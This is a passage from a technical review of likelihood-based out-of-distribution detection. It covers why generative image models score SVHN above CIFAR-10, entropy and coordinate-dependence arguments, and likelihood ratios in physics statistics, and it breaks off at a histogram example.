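which cannot be negative whatever the weights are. This agrees with the failure of the five-model ensemble and with the persistence of the gap during training. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. They also checked a consequence. Moving every pixel value towards the middle grey reduces the variance of a data set, and it raised the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and SVHN alike.

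The approximation is exact for the one-dimensional Gaussians in the first table, because the log-density of a Gaussian is quadratic. The narrower data score higher by (1 − s²)/2 nats on average, or 0.375 nats at s = 0.5.

The calculation is much weaker for images, and Nalisnick and colleagues call it crude. A quadratic fitted at the mean image is reliable only near that image, but a typical CIFAR-10 pixel lies about 63 grey levels out of 256 from its mean. The two mean images also differ by up to 38 levels in places. The curvature formula uses only the network's convolution weights and leaves out the networks that compute the shifts, although those shifts vary with the image. A flow with constant derivatives would be a linear map with a Gaussian density, so the calculation in effect replaces Glow with a Gaussian. The result that holds for all weights also does not extend to the ordinary Glow,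 whose volume term has a curvature of unknown sign.

A recent experiment contradicts the variance explanation directly. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, added faint Gaussian noise to SVHN images before scoring them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The noise raised the variance of SVHN pixels only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10. The second-order analysis therefore predicts almost no change, yet the ranking reversed completely and the noisy house numbers fell below the CIFAR-10 images. (The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but its other figures match only if that is the standard deviation, about 1.6 grey levels.)

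### Entropy instead of variance

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, drop the approximation and use the identity itself. Unfamiliar data from q outscore training data from p\* on average whenever

entropy(q) + KL(q, model) < entropy(p\*) + KL(p\*, model).

Even with a perfect model, for which the last term is zero, the inequality can hold if the unfamiliar data have much lower entropy. The inequality also fits the asymmetry, because when the model is trained on the simpler data set, the unfamiliar data have both higher entropy and a larger misfit, and both lower their likelihood.

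A higher average score for unfamiliar images does not guarantee that most of them outscore familiar images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that an unfamiliar image will usually outscore a familiar one if the gap between the averages is large compared with the spread of the scores. If the gap is μ and the variance of the difference between the scores of a random unfamiliar image and a random familiar one is σ², the probability that the unfamiliar image scores higher is at least 1 − σ²/μ².

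High dimension makes this condition easy to meet. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian and the unfamiliar data follow the same Gaussian with a standard deviation 10% smaller. In one dimension, a random unfamiliar point scores higher than a random ordinary one 53% of the time. In 3,072 independent dimensions, the unfamiliar data have 324 nats less entropy than the ordinary data and a KL divergence of 32 nats from the model, so their average score is 292 nats higher. The difference between a random unfamiliar score and a random ordinary one has a standard deviation of about 50 nats. By Chebyshev's inequality, the unfamiliar point therefore scores higher in at least 97% of pairs, and the true share is almost 100%.

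Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies of the image sets, because entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions. Ignoring sampling error, the scores that Nalisnick and colleagues published still give some bounds, because no model can average fewer bits than the entropy of the data it scores. The Glow trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on held-out SVHN images, so the entropy of SVHN is at most 2.057 bits per dimension. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.389 on the same images, so at least 0.332 bits per dimension of that score, or about 1,020 bits per image, is KL divergence between the SVHN distribution and the model. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits SVHN very poorly, even though it gives SVHN images high likelihoods.

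The entropy of CIFAR-10 has a known upper bound but no comparable lower bound. For that entropy to be as low as SVHN's, misfit would have to account for at least 1.4 of Glow's 3.464 bits. It accounts for at least 0.34, because the PixelCNN of Zhang and colleagues reaches 3.12 bits. Another 1.06 bits of misfit that neither network could remove seems unlikely, but these figures don't rule it out.

A source that always produces the same grey image has zero entropy, so its entire score of 0.589 bits per dimension, about 1,800 bits per image, is KL divergence. The grey image still scores far better than any of the real data sets in the table.

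The identity is true of any model and any data, so it does not explain why the KL divergence for SVHN is small enough for the difference in entropy to outweigh it. If house numbers could never occur in the distribution CIFAR-10 was drawn from, a perfect model would give them zero density and the divergence would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this and accept that poor model fit may be part of the cause.

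### From data sets to single images

Entropy is a property of a distribution, but a detector usually has to judge a single image. An autoregressive model's pixel-by-pixel predictions can connect the two. In a smooth region, the neighbouring pixels almost determine the next value, so the model can put most of its probability on the correct value. In grass or fur, the next value is hard to predict and takes more bits to encode. Images of house numbers have large smooth areas, and a rule such as "the next pixel is probably close to this one" works on them even if a network learned it from images of animals and vehicles.

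Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 but restricted it to predicting each pixel from neighbours at most three pixels away. Its samples have no recognisable content, yet it scored 3.25 bits per dimension on held-out CIFAR-10 images, slightly worse than the full model's 3.12. On SVHN's images of house numbers, both models scored 2.13. Short-range regularities shared by the two data sets are therefore enough to produce the high likelihood of the house numbers.

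Within CIFAR-10 itself, simple images also score higher than complicated ones. Lu and colleagues ranked the test images by density under several networks and compared the rankings with the size of each image as a compressed JPEG file. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that smaller files always had higher densities. The correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN), 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, which predicts pixels with the transformer architecture used in language models. The clearest exception was DINOv2, an image encoder not designed to estimate density. Its rankings of enlarged CIFAR-10 images hardly agreed with those of the other three models. On ImageNet, which has larger images, DINOv2 also tended to rank simpler images higher.

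Networks can learn this order without many simple images in the training set. Lu and colleagues retrained three networks on only the 10% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest density, which are the most complicated, and all three ranked the test images much as before. They then trained each network on a single complicated image. The rankings from Glow and iGPT still correlated with the originals at 0.84 or more, but the correlation for PixelCNN++ dropped to 0.13.

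A network trained on one image is not a good model of CIFAR-10, so its ranking cannot come from an accurate estimate of that distribution. Some of the order may come from the architecture, since even an untrained Glow had a correlation of 0.48 with the trained one. For an untrained iGPT the correlation was only 0.03, so its order emerged only with training.

### Raising the entropy of the inputs

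If low entropy raises the likelihood of unfamiliar images, adding randomness to them should lower it. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, first tested this by adding Gaussian noise only to the SVHN images, which they already knew were out-of-distribution. With very faint noise, a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 still tended to assign higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. Once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the AUROC approached 1.

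The identity explains much of this. Images with independent noise added have at least as much entropy as the noise itself. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or 2.56 grey levels, that is 3.40 bits per dimension. No model can average below this on such images, and it is close to the 3.464 that Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow averaged on CIFAR-10. The fainter noise that Lu and colleagues used has an entropy of 2.76 bits, already above the 2.389 that clean SVHN images scored. This minimum is too low to explain the full reversal they saw, so the rest must come from the images' own entropy, a larger KL divergence or both.

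A real detector does not know which images are foreign. Kim and Yoon therefore adjust the noise to each image's resemblance to the training data:

1. A separate network, ResNet-152, already trained on ImageNet, converts every training image into a list of features, which the method stores.
2. It does the same for a new image and finds the highest cosine similarity, λ, to any stored image.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4(1 − λ) to the new image (0.3(1 − λ) when the flow is Glow), so less familiar images receive more noise.
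4. The flow scores the noisy image, and a low likelihood marks it as out-of-distribution.

They also tried a version that discards the image after step 2 and gives the flow only noise of a similarly adjusted strength. The AUROCs below are for flows trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. ResFlow is a flow built from invertible residual networks.

| Score | ResFlow | Glow |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the original image | 0.026 | 0.081 |
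| Likelihood of the image plus noise | 0.992 | 0.977 |
| Likelihood of noise alone | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Similarity λ alone, with no flow | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The method almost completely reverses the ranking, but the last row shows that the similarity score detects SVHN at least as well without any flow. Kim and Yoon do not claim to beat it. When the flow receives only noise, it measures the strength of that noise, and all the information about the image comes from ResNet-152. The experiment is good evidence that a flow's likelihood depends heavily on how random its input is, but weak evidence that the method is a better detector.

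Kim and Yoon also tested whether the flow adds anything when similarity is less reliable. They replaced λ with simulated values that separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.76. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the full method raised this to 0.816. But the unaltered likelihood already scored 0.997 in this direction, which is the easy one, so adding the simulated values made a nearly perfect detector considerably worse.

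Another of their tests shows that entropy is not the only factor. They used pure Gaussian noise as the out-of-distribution input and increased its strength. The flow trained on CelebA began to detect the noise at about the same strength as the flow trained on SVHN, and at a lower strength than the one trained on CIFAR-10, although they consider the entropy of CelebA and CIFAR-10 comparable. They attribute the difference to the KL divergence, which their method does not control.

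### Retests on newer models

The inversion between CIFAR-10 and SVHN has persisted across several architectures. In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues found it in a continuous flow trained by flow matching, a more recent method that trains a network to move noise to data along smooth paths. Kim and Yoon report an AUROC of 0.026 for ResFlow, even lower than their figure for Glow.

Results for the two greyscale data sets, FashionMNIST and MNIST, have been less consistent. Kim and Yoon's flows trained on FashionMNIST detected MNIST with AUROCs of 0.880 and 0.736, so in most pairs of one image from each set, the FashionMNIST image had the higher likelihood. Kim and Yoon had enlarged the images and copied the grey channel into three colour channels, which changes the distribution the flow has to learn and may explain the difference from the 2018 result.

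Most of the evidence suggests that diffusion models also give simpler images higher likelihoods than their training images. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, scored images by the lower bound on log-likelihood obtained from diffusion training. A model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.091 against SVHN, nearly as bad as Glow's. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) also reports that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels gives SVHN the higher likelihood. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) proposes that the density of both flows and diffusion models peaks sharply around simple images, in regions so small that they contain almost no probability.

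*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports the one clear exception, in which the lower bound alone separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.941. Heng and colleagues used the same kind of bound on the same pair of data sets and obtained almost the opposite ranking. The difference must therefore come from details such as the architecture, the training or how each team computed the bound, and a diffusion model's score on this pair can't be predicted just from knowing that it is a diffusion model.

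The higher scores of simpler images are easier to see in larger pictures. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes an algorithm that steers a diffusion model towards images of unusually high density. The algorithm produced blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training sets contained no cartoons. The estimated density of an image also rose as its compressed file size fell.

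## Dependence on the choice of coordinates

Changing the unit of length, as in the example of the snapping wire, multiplies a density by the same factor everywhere, so the ranking of points by density stays the same. Replacing a decay time with its square root multiplies the density by different factors at different points, which can change the ranking.

To find the factor, suppose that y is a smooth function of x that always increases or always decreases. A short interval of width dx around x corresponds to an interval of width |dy/dx| dx around y. The same outcomes fall in both intervals, so both have the same probability, and therefore

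p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |dy/dx|.

The density falls where the map spreads points apart and rises where it crowds them together. With several variables, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant replaces |dy/dx|. It is the factor by which the map multiplies small volumes, and its logarithm is the volume term in a normalizing flow.

### The square root of a decay time

Heinrich applies the formula to the exponential distribution of decay times by substituting t = x². The density of x is (2x/τ)e^(−x²/τ), so the negative log-likelihood of N decays is

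−ln L(τ) = N(ln τ + t̄/τ) − Σ ln(2√tᵢ).

The last term does not contain τ, so the best-fit lifetime is still the mean decay time, and the ratio of the likelihoods at two lifetimes is unchanged. But it depends on the data, so the maximised likelihood now varies between samples with the same mean. The table gives −ln L_max for 100 decays with a mean of 2, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

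| Variable | Typical exponential sample | Every decay at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| t | 169 | 169 |
| √t | 94 | 65 |
| t² | 251 | 308 |

The two samples have the same likelihood in terms of t. The sample of identical times has the higher likelihood by 29 nats in terms of √t, and the genuine exponential sample has the higher likelihood by 57 nats in terms of t². Heinrich points out that the physicist is free to choose the variable and can therefore make the supposed measure of fit take almost any value.

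### Mapping any density to a uniform one

If a density has no unknown parameters, a change of variable can always make it uniform, and the likelihood is then the same for all data. Heinrich credits this argument to *Statistical Methods in Experimental Physics*, the 1971 textbook by Eadie and colleagues.

For an exponential distribution with known lifetime τ, the variable is u = 1 − e^(−t/τ), the probability of a decay before time t. Its derivative with respect to t is the density of t. The density of u is the density of t divided by this derivative, so it equals 1 for every u between 0 and 1, and the likelihood of any sample is also 1.

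*A Measure of the Goodness of Fit in Unbinned Likelihood Fits*, by Raja, uses the same map after a fit, with the parameters fixed at their best-fit values. Raja's longer paper, *A General Theory of Goodness of Fit in Likelihood Fits*, gives the example of an exponential curve fitted to data between 1 and 5. A second data set plainly does not follow the curve and has a lower likelihood in the original variable, but both data sets have a likelihood of 1 in the new variable. Raja concludes that a measure of fit must not depend on the choice of variable, and that the likelihood therefore cannot measure goodness of fit.

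The map loses no information. Data that follow the fitted curve spread evenly between 0 and 1, while other data pile up in some places and leave gaps in others. A histogram in the new variable would show the poor fit, but the likelihood cannot, because it is 1 wherever the points fall.

### An invariance principle for anomaly detection

Le Lan and Dinh make the corresponding argument about out-of-distribution detection, without citing the physicists. They begin with classification. A photograph of a dog and a compressed or encrypted file of that photograph are two representations of the same dog. If an invertible map connects two representations, they contain the same information, so a perfect classifier should give the same answer for both.

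They propose the same requirement for anomaly detection. With unlimited data and model capacity, whether an input is judged anomalous should not depend on any continuous, invertible change of representation. They accept that some representations make learning easier in practice, but argue that this advantage should disappear in the ideal case.

Density scoring violates this principle even when the data are Gaussian and the model is perfect. A three-dimensional standard Gaussian has its highest density at the centre in Cartesian coordinates. If we instead describe each point by its distance r from the centre and two angles, the density gains a factor of r². Along any fixed direction, it is then zero at the centre and highest at r = √2, so density scoring ranks the centre as the least normal point instead of the most normal.

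Le Lan and Dinh also extend the uniformising map to many dimensions, using the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement. It replaces the first coordinate by the probability of a smaller value, as in the exponential example, and each later coordinate by the probability of a smaller value given all the earlier coordinates. The result is uniform on a cube with sides of length 1, so density scoring gives every input there the same score. Typicality tests, which accept inputs whose log-density is close to the average, accept every input there.

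### Choosing the score in advance

Two further results show how freely a change of representation can alter densities. Both assume that the true density p is positive throughout a convex space of inputs. Other researchers dispute this assumption for photographs.

Proposition 1 starts from any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. It states that a continuous, invertible map f exists for which the density of the transformed data at f(x) is exactly s(x). The proof changes only the last of the D coordinates, replacing it by

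z_D = ∫ p(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) dt,

with the integral running from 0 to x_D. Because the other coordinates stay the same, the Jacobian determinant is just the derivative of z_D with respect to x_D, which is p(x)/s(x). Dividing p(x) by this leaves s(x).

For example, a map can give a one-dimensional standard Gaussian a score of 0.1 within 0.5 of the mean and 1 everywhere else. (A smooth approximation to this step satisfies the continuity condition.) The central band holds 38.3% of the probability, so the map stretches it to a length of 3.83. It squeezes each infinite tail, which holds 30.9%, into a length of 0.309. Any threshold between 0.1 and 1 then rejects the middle of the distribution and accepts both tails.

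Requiring a standard distribution, such as the Gaussian to which many flows map their data, does not remove the dependence on coordinates. By Proposition 2, in two or more dimensions, for any two points in the interior of the space, there is a continuous, invertible map that exchanges their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

The proof first makes the distribution uniform and, if necessary, stretches the space so that a disc (or ball) containing both points fits inside it. It then rotates the disc about the midpoint between the points, by an angle that depends on the distance from the midpoint. The angle is a half-turn at the two points, which swaps them, and falls to zero at the disc's edge. This rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform. Undoing the first steps then restores the original distribution.

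In a two-dimensional standard Gaussian with an inlier at the centre and an outlier three standard deviations away, the density at the inlier is 90 times the density at the outlier. The map reverses this ratio, but it is a very strange map. In the uniform coordinates, the outlier lies only 0.00135 from the edge of the square, so the rotation has to fall from a half-turn to zero across a ring no wider than that.

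Suppose a method follows the invariance principle and decides which points are outliers from the distribution alone. For any two points, Proposition 2 gives a map that exchanges them and leaves the distribution unchanged. The method must choose the same outliers before and after the map, because the distribution is the same. The principle also requires the outliers to move with the map, so either both points are outliers or neither is. This holds for every pair of points, so the method must accept everything or reject everything.

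A detector whose only input is the distribution therefore cannot satisfy the principle. Classification avoids the problem because each object keeps its label when the coordinates change, but anomaly detection has no labels. A researcher who uses a density detector has to give up full invariance, and the choice of coordinates then acts as an assumption about what anomalies look like. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that such assumptions should be explicit. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) cites their result to support the statement that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good anomaly detection.

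### White pixels among black ones

Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in ordinary pixel coordinates. They draw 15,625 coloured pixels and arrange them in a square. Each pixel is a point in a three-dimensional space of red, green and blue values. Black pixels spread evenly over a cube with sides of 10 units, while white and dark grey pixels each occupy a cube with sides of 1 unit.

| Colour | Share of pixels | Volume occupied | Density |
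|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99.89% | 1,000 | 0.000999 |
| White | 0.10% | 1 | 0.000999 |
| Dark grey | 0.01% | 1 | 0.0001 |

These figures give white a weight of 1/1001 among the non-grey pixels, which makes the white and black densities equal. The paper prints the weight as 1001⁻³, apparently by mistake. With that weight, white would have by far the lowest density, and density scoring would flag it, contrary to what Le Lan and Dinh say.

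They argue that a person looking at the picture would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, whereas density scoring picks out the grey ones. This argument is only partly persuasive. The picture contains about 16 white pixels and one or two grey ones, so it is reasonable for the detector to flag grey, the rarest colour. A viewer overlooks the grey pixels because they are hard to tell from black.

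The equal density of white and black is the stronger evidence. Black pixels are 1,000 times as common as white ones but are spread over 1,000 times the volume, which is again the effect of entropy. If we remove the grey pixels and double the share of white to 0.2%, white has twice the density of black. Density scoring then ranks every black pixel as less normal than every white one, even though 99.8% of the picture is black.

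Whether that ranking is wrong depends on what counts as one colour. If each cube with sides of 1 unit is a separate colour, white is more common than any single shade of black. White is an anomaly only if the thousand black shades are grouped together, and that grouping does not follow from the distances between pixel values.

### Ordinary changes of coordinates

A defender of density scoring can object that nobody gives a detector images transformed by the swirling map of Proposition 2, and that a fair test should use pixels, the standard format. Le Lan and Dinh concede that, as far as they know, people rarely tamper with inputs to mislead density methods. But they reply that inputs have already been transformed in ways that users do not fully understand. Manufacturers tune the colour response of film and sensors, software adjusts contrast, and the makers of data sets such as CIFAR-10 shrink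 their pictures.

The conversion between stored pixel values and light intensity shows how large such effects can be. Image files usually store roughly the 1/2.2 power of the intensity, so a stored value v, scaled from 0 to 1, corresponds to an intensity of v^2.2. The density of the intensities is the density of the stored values divided by 2.2v^1.2 for each value. If every stored value in one image is half the corresponding value in another, the conversion raises the darker image's log-likelihood by 1.2 bits per dimension relative to the brighter one's. That is more than the gap of 1.075 bits between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in Glow. The two data sets have similar average brightness, so the conversion need not reverse their ranking, but it would reorder many individual images.

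In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of coordinate choice on searches that look for new particles by flagging collisions of unusually low density. They brought Le Lan and Dinh's argument to physicists, who often take the logarithm of a mass before analysis because masses span a wide range.

For example, suppose the logarithm of a mass follows a standard Gaussian. A detector that uses the density of the logarithm and rejects the 5% of events with the lowest density flags logarithms below −1.96 or above 1.96. The density of the mass itself is highest where the logarithm is −1, so a detector that uses this density and also rejects 5% of events flags logarithms below about −3.65 or above about 1.65. An event whose logarithm is −3 is therefore flagged by the first detector but not by the second, even though both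 reject the same share of events.

Kasieczka and colleagues used simulated collisions that produce two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. They trained a normalizing flow on ordinary collisions, once using the two jet masses as inputs and once using their logarithms, and selected the 1% of events with the lowest density each time. The two selections shared only about 20% of their events. Replacing one of two measures of a jet's internal structure with a ratio had a similar but weaker effect.

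Some of the disagreement may be estimation error, since both densities came from trained networks. But perfect estimates would also give different rankings, because the density of the log masses equals the density of the masses multiplied by the product of the two masses.

In an artificial test, the signal was a Gaussian shifted by one standard deviation from the background. A flow detected it reasonably well in the original coordinates but failed after a change of coordinates made the background uniform. When a hyperbolic tangent map crowded the signal into a region of high background density, selecting low-density events systematically removed signal events.

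Kasieczka and colleagues argue that no set of coordinates is best in advance, but that each particular kind of signal has a set that suits it best. They conclude that a search should try several sets, not that physicists should abandon density methods. This is sound advice when simulated signals are available for comparison, but it helps less when nobody can say what the anomalies might be.

Some researchers replace pixels with features from another network. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* fits a diffusion model to the output of a pre-trained encoder, and Järve and colleagues do the same with ResNet-18 features, to test whether pixel space is the source of the failures. An encoder usually discards information, so using one changes more than an invertible change of coordinates does. Its features can bring distances closer to human judgements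 of similarity. However, Le Lan and Dinh note that even features containing only relevant information can be rescaled one at a time to impose an arbitrary ranking. Good features therefore improve the assumption built into a density detector, but the detector still relies on it.

### P-values that use the density

A P-value computed from the density can still depend on the choice of coordinates, even though it is a probability. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, proposed such a P-value for checking Bayesian models. Averaging the model over the prior distribution of its parameters gives a predictive distribution for the data. The P-value is the probability, under that distribution, of data whose density is no higher than that of the observed data.

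*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives a discrete example with ten trials. The prior for the chance of success has a mean of 0.2 and carries about as much weight as 20 earlier trials. If eight trials succeed, the P-value is the total probability of eight, nine or ten successes, since no other outcome is as improbable as eight. This total is 0.0013, which casts doubt on the model. If three succeed, the same calculation gives 0.49 (Box prints 0.42), which gives no reason to question the model.

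With continuous data, this P-value depends on which variable is used to describe the data. Suppose an exponential model with mean 2 is tested on a single decay at t = 0.01. The density of t is highest at zero, so almost every other time has a lower density and the P-value is 0.995. The density of √t is highest at √t = 1 and falls to zero at √t = 0, so the same decay has a P-value of 0.044, low enough to reject the model at the usual 5% level.

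Evans and Jang (2010), in *Invariant P-values for Model Checking*, propose a correction based on the finite precision of measurement. A recorded value stands for a small cell of possible values. If all cells have the same volume, the probability of a cell is nearly proportional to the density inside it, so comparing densities amounts to comparing probabilities. A change of variable stretches some cells more than others, and the correction divides out this distortion. For an invertible map, the corrected P-value always equals the P-value in the variable that was originally measured.

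A statistic such as a sum of squares takes the same value for many different data sets. For each value t of the statistic, Evans and Jang add up the original density over all the data sets that produce t, again without the distortion. They prove that replacing the statistic with an invertible function of it, such as its square root, does not change the resulting P-value.

The answer still depends on what the instrument measured, as their example of a chi-squared statistic shows. The sum of the squares of two independent standard Gaussian measurements follows an exponential distribution with mean 2. If an instrument records the sum directly, in cells of equal width, a value of 0.01 has a P-value of 0.995. If the instrument records the two measurements and the analyst computes the sum, the corrected P-value is 0.044. If the analyst checks the pair of measurements instead of their sum, the P-value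 is 0.995 again. The correction removes the effect of relabelling a statistic, but the analyst must still choose the statistic.

Evans and Jang's approach gives someone who defends pixel coordinates a principled reason to prefer the coordinate system in which measurements are equally precise. The data file may use a different scale. For example, if a detector measures energy to within a fixed percentage, cells of equal width belong on a logarithmic scale. Evans and Jang mention that accuracy may vary in this way but do not pursue it. Equal precision also need not have anything to do with which inputs a person would call foreign.

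### What remains for discrete data

Discrete data have probabilities instead of densities, and an invertible relabelling leaves every probability unchanged. Digital images are discrete, since their pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A PixelCNN assigns probabilities to these numbers directly, so relabelling them cannot change how it ranks images. PixelCNNs trained on CIFAR-10 still give SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. Relabelling cannot remove this inversion, and the argument from continuous changes of variable does not explain it by itself.

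The choice of coordinates still matters when someone groups values into bins. Suppose a physicist sorts decay times t, with a mean of 2, into bins of width 0.1. The first bin has the highest probability, 4.9%. If the physicist bins √t instead, using the same width, the first bin covers only times up to 0.01 and has a probability of 0.5%, while the bin for √t between 1.0 and 1.1 has a probability of 6.0%. If the physicist chooses bins with equal probabilities, all sequences of binned values of a given length have the same likelihood, as with the uniformising map.

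Le Lan and Dinh point out that similar choices arise with text. Language models usually assign probabilities to tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the designer decides how to divide the text into them. Some systems also reduce words to their dictionary forms, so that "ran" and "running" count as the same item. Merging items adds their probabilities, which can change which texts count as improbable.

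The example of the black and white pixels has a close parallel in messages. Suppose people make an ordinary request in 1,000 equally common wordings, which together account for 10% of all messages, while a strange request always has the same wording and accounts for 0.1%. Each wording of the ordinary request then has a probability of 0.01%, a tenth of the strange request's. If messages are grouped by meaning, the ordinary request is 100 times as probable as the strange one.

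The average score per token also depends on the designer's choice of vocabulary. A text with a total score of 60 bits averages 6 bits per token if the vocabulary splits it into 10 tokens, but 4 if it splits it into 15. Le Lan and Dinh consider methods that use the probabilities of groups more transparent than density scoring, because the user must choose the groups deliberately.

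## The implicit uniform alternative and likelihood ratios

A likelihood value changes with the choice of variable, but the ratio of two likelihoods does not. Heinrich uses such a ratio to explain what the raw value measures. Let H₀ be the hypothesis that the data come from the model, and let H₁ be the hypothesis that they come from a flat density. H₁ is flat in whichever variables the physicist has chosen, and it covers the region where the data lie. It gives every sample of the same size the same likelihood, so

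L(data under H₀) / L(data under H₁) = L(data under H₀) / constant.

Ranking samples by their likelihood therefore ranks them by the likelihood ratio of the model to a flat density. For 100 decays with a mean time of 2, the fitted exponential has a −ln L_max of 169.3. A density that is flat between 0 and 20 has a −ln L of 299.6 for any 100 times in that range, so the log-likelihood ratio of the exponential to the flat density is 130.3 nats. Extending the flat density to 40 would add 69.3 nats to the log-likelihood ratio of every such sample and leave the ranking unchanged.

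### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Statisticians have long used such ratios to compare hypotheses. Lyons distinguishes simple hypotheses, which have no free parameters, from composite ones, which do. For two simple hypotheses, H₀ and H₁, a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 shows that the likelihood ratio is the best statistic for telling them apart. Among all tests that wrongly reject H₀ at a given rate, the one that rejects H₀ when the ratio of its likelihood to that of H₁ falls below a threshold detects H₁ most often.

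Each outcome on which a test rejects H₀ adds its probability under H₀ to the false alarm rate and its probability under H₁ to the detection rate. Suppose there are three outcomes and the analyst allows a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Outcome | Probability under H₀ | Probability under H₁ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% |
| B | 5% | 40% |
| C | 94% | 58% |

The best test rejects H₀ when B occurs and detects H₁ 40% of the time. A test that starts with the least probable outcome under H₀ rejects when A occurs, and it can't also reject on B without exceeding the allowed false-positive rate, so it detects H₁ only 2% of the time. The two tests would agree if H₁ gave all outcomes the same probability, so rejecting the lowest likelihoods is best against a uniform alternative but can be poor against others.

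### What the flat alternative explains

This reading accounts for the effect of changing variables. A density flat in √t is proportional to 1/√t as a function of t, so it gives more weight to short decay times. A genuine exponential sample contains many short times, which this alternative fits fairly well. The ratio is therefore lower for the genuine sample than for 100 decays at exactly t = 2. A density flat in t² is proportional to t and gives more weight to long times, which reverses the ranking. If the physicist chooses the variable in which the model is flat, the two hypotheses are identical and no data can distinguish them.

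The implicit uniform alternative also explains why the maximised likelihood depends on the fitted parameters. An exponential with a long lifetime is flatter than one with a short lifetime, so the expected ratio depends on a lifetime that the physicist does not know. A Gaussian with known width and unknown mean avoids the circularity because moving it sideways does not change how flat it is. Heinrich adds that a weak dependence would be tolerable. If the P-value stayed between 20% and 30% for all plausible parameter values, the physicist could still accept the fit, provided the statistic was otherwise sound.

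For images, the uniform alternative is random pixels, to which a uniform density assigns 8 bits per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10. Its log-likelihood exceeds that of the uniform density by 4.5 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and by 5.6 on SVHN, so house numbers look even less like random pixels than the training photographs do. The model assigns actual random pixels almost twice as many bits as the uniform density does, and density scoring detects them almost perfectly.

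Bishop makes the same comparison explicitly in his argument for density thresholds, where he assumes that novel inputs are uniformly distributed over some region. The share of inputs he expects to be novel affects only where to set the threshold.

A test between two hypotheses cannot show that both are wrong. Suppose we compare a fair coin with one that lands heads 70% of the time, and 100 tosses all come up tails. The ratio favours the fair coin by a factor of (0.5/0.3)¹⁰⁰, or about 10²², although a fair coin would almost never produce such a run. Likewise, the exponential has the same 130.3-nat advantage over a flat density when every decay occurs at t = 2. The advantage means that the flat density describes the sample worse, not that the exponential describes it well, so Heinrich concludes that a test between two named hypotheses is not a goodness-of-fit test.

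### Why ratios survive a change of variables

Suppose p and q are two densities for x, and y is a smooth, invertible function of x. Both densities change by the same factor, which cancels:

p_Y(y) / q_Y(y) = [p_X(x) / |dy/dx|] / [q_X(x) / |dy/dx|] = p_X(x) / q_X(x).

For a decay at t = 4, exponentials with mean lifetimes of 1 and 2 have densities of 0.0183 and 0.0677. Changing the variable to √t multiplies both densities by 4, so their ratio stays at 0.271. With several variables, the Jacobian determinant cancels in the same way. The KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so it also stays the same under a change of variables, whereas the entropy of continuous data does not.

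The Jacobian factors in a likelihood ratio cancel only if the analyst transforms the alternative density along with the model. Raw likelihood doesn't meet this condition because its implicit alternative is a new uniform density after each change of variable, rather than the old one transformed.

An explicit rival also avoids Le Lan and Dinh's result that a detector cannot satisfy their invariance principle if its only input is the distribution of ordinary data. A detector based on a ratio takes a second distribution as input, and the maps in their proof will generally alter that distribution. The analyst then has to defend the choice of rival instead of a coordinate system.

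Heinrich accepts that likelihood ratios are invariant but says it is unclear how to turn them into a useful test of fit for unbinned data in general. Physicists have a standard way to do this for histograms.

### A ratio for histograms

Steve Baker and Robert Cousins described it in *Clarification of the Use of Chi-Square and Likelihood Functions in Fits to Histograms* (1984). They compare the fitted model with one that predicts every bin exactly. If a bin contains n events and the model expects μ, the Poisson probability is e^(−μ)μⁿ/n!. Dividing by the same expression with μ = n cancels the factorial, and minus twice the logarithm of the ratio, summed over the bins, is

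2 Σ [μ − n + n ln(n/μ)].

A bin with no events contributes 2μ. Suppose a model with no fitted parameters makes the following predictions for three bins.

| Bin | Expected | Observed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 28 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 50 | 47 | 0.18 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 3.91 |

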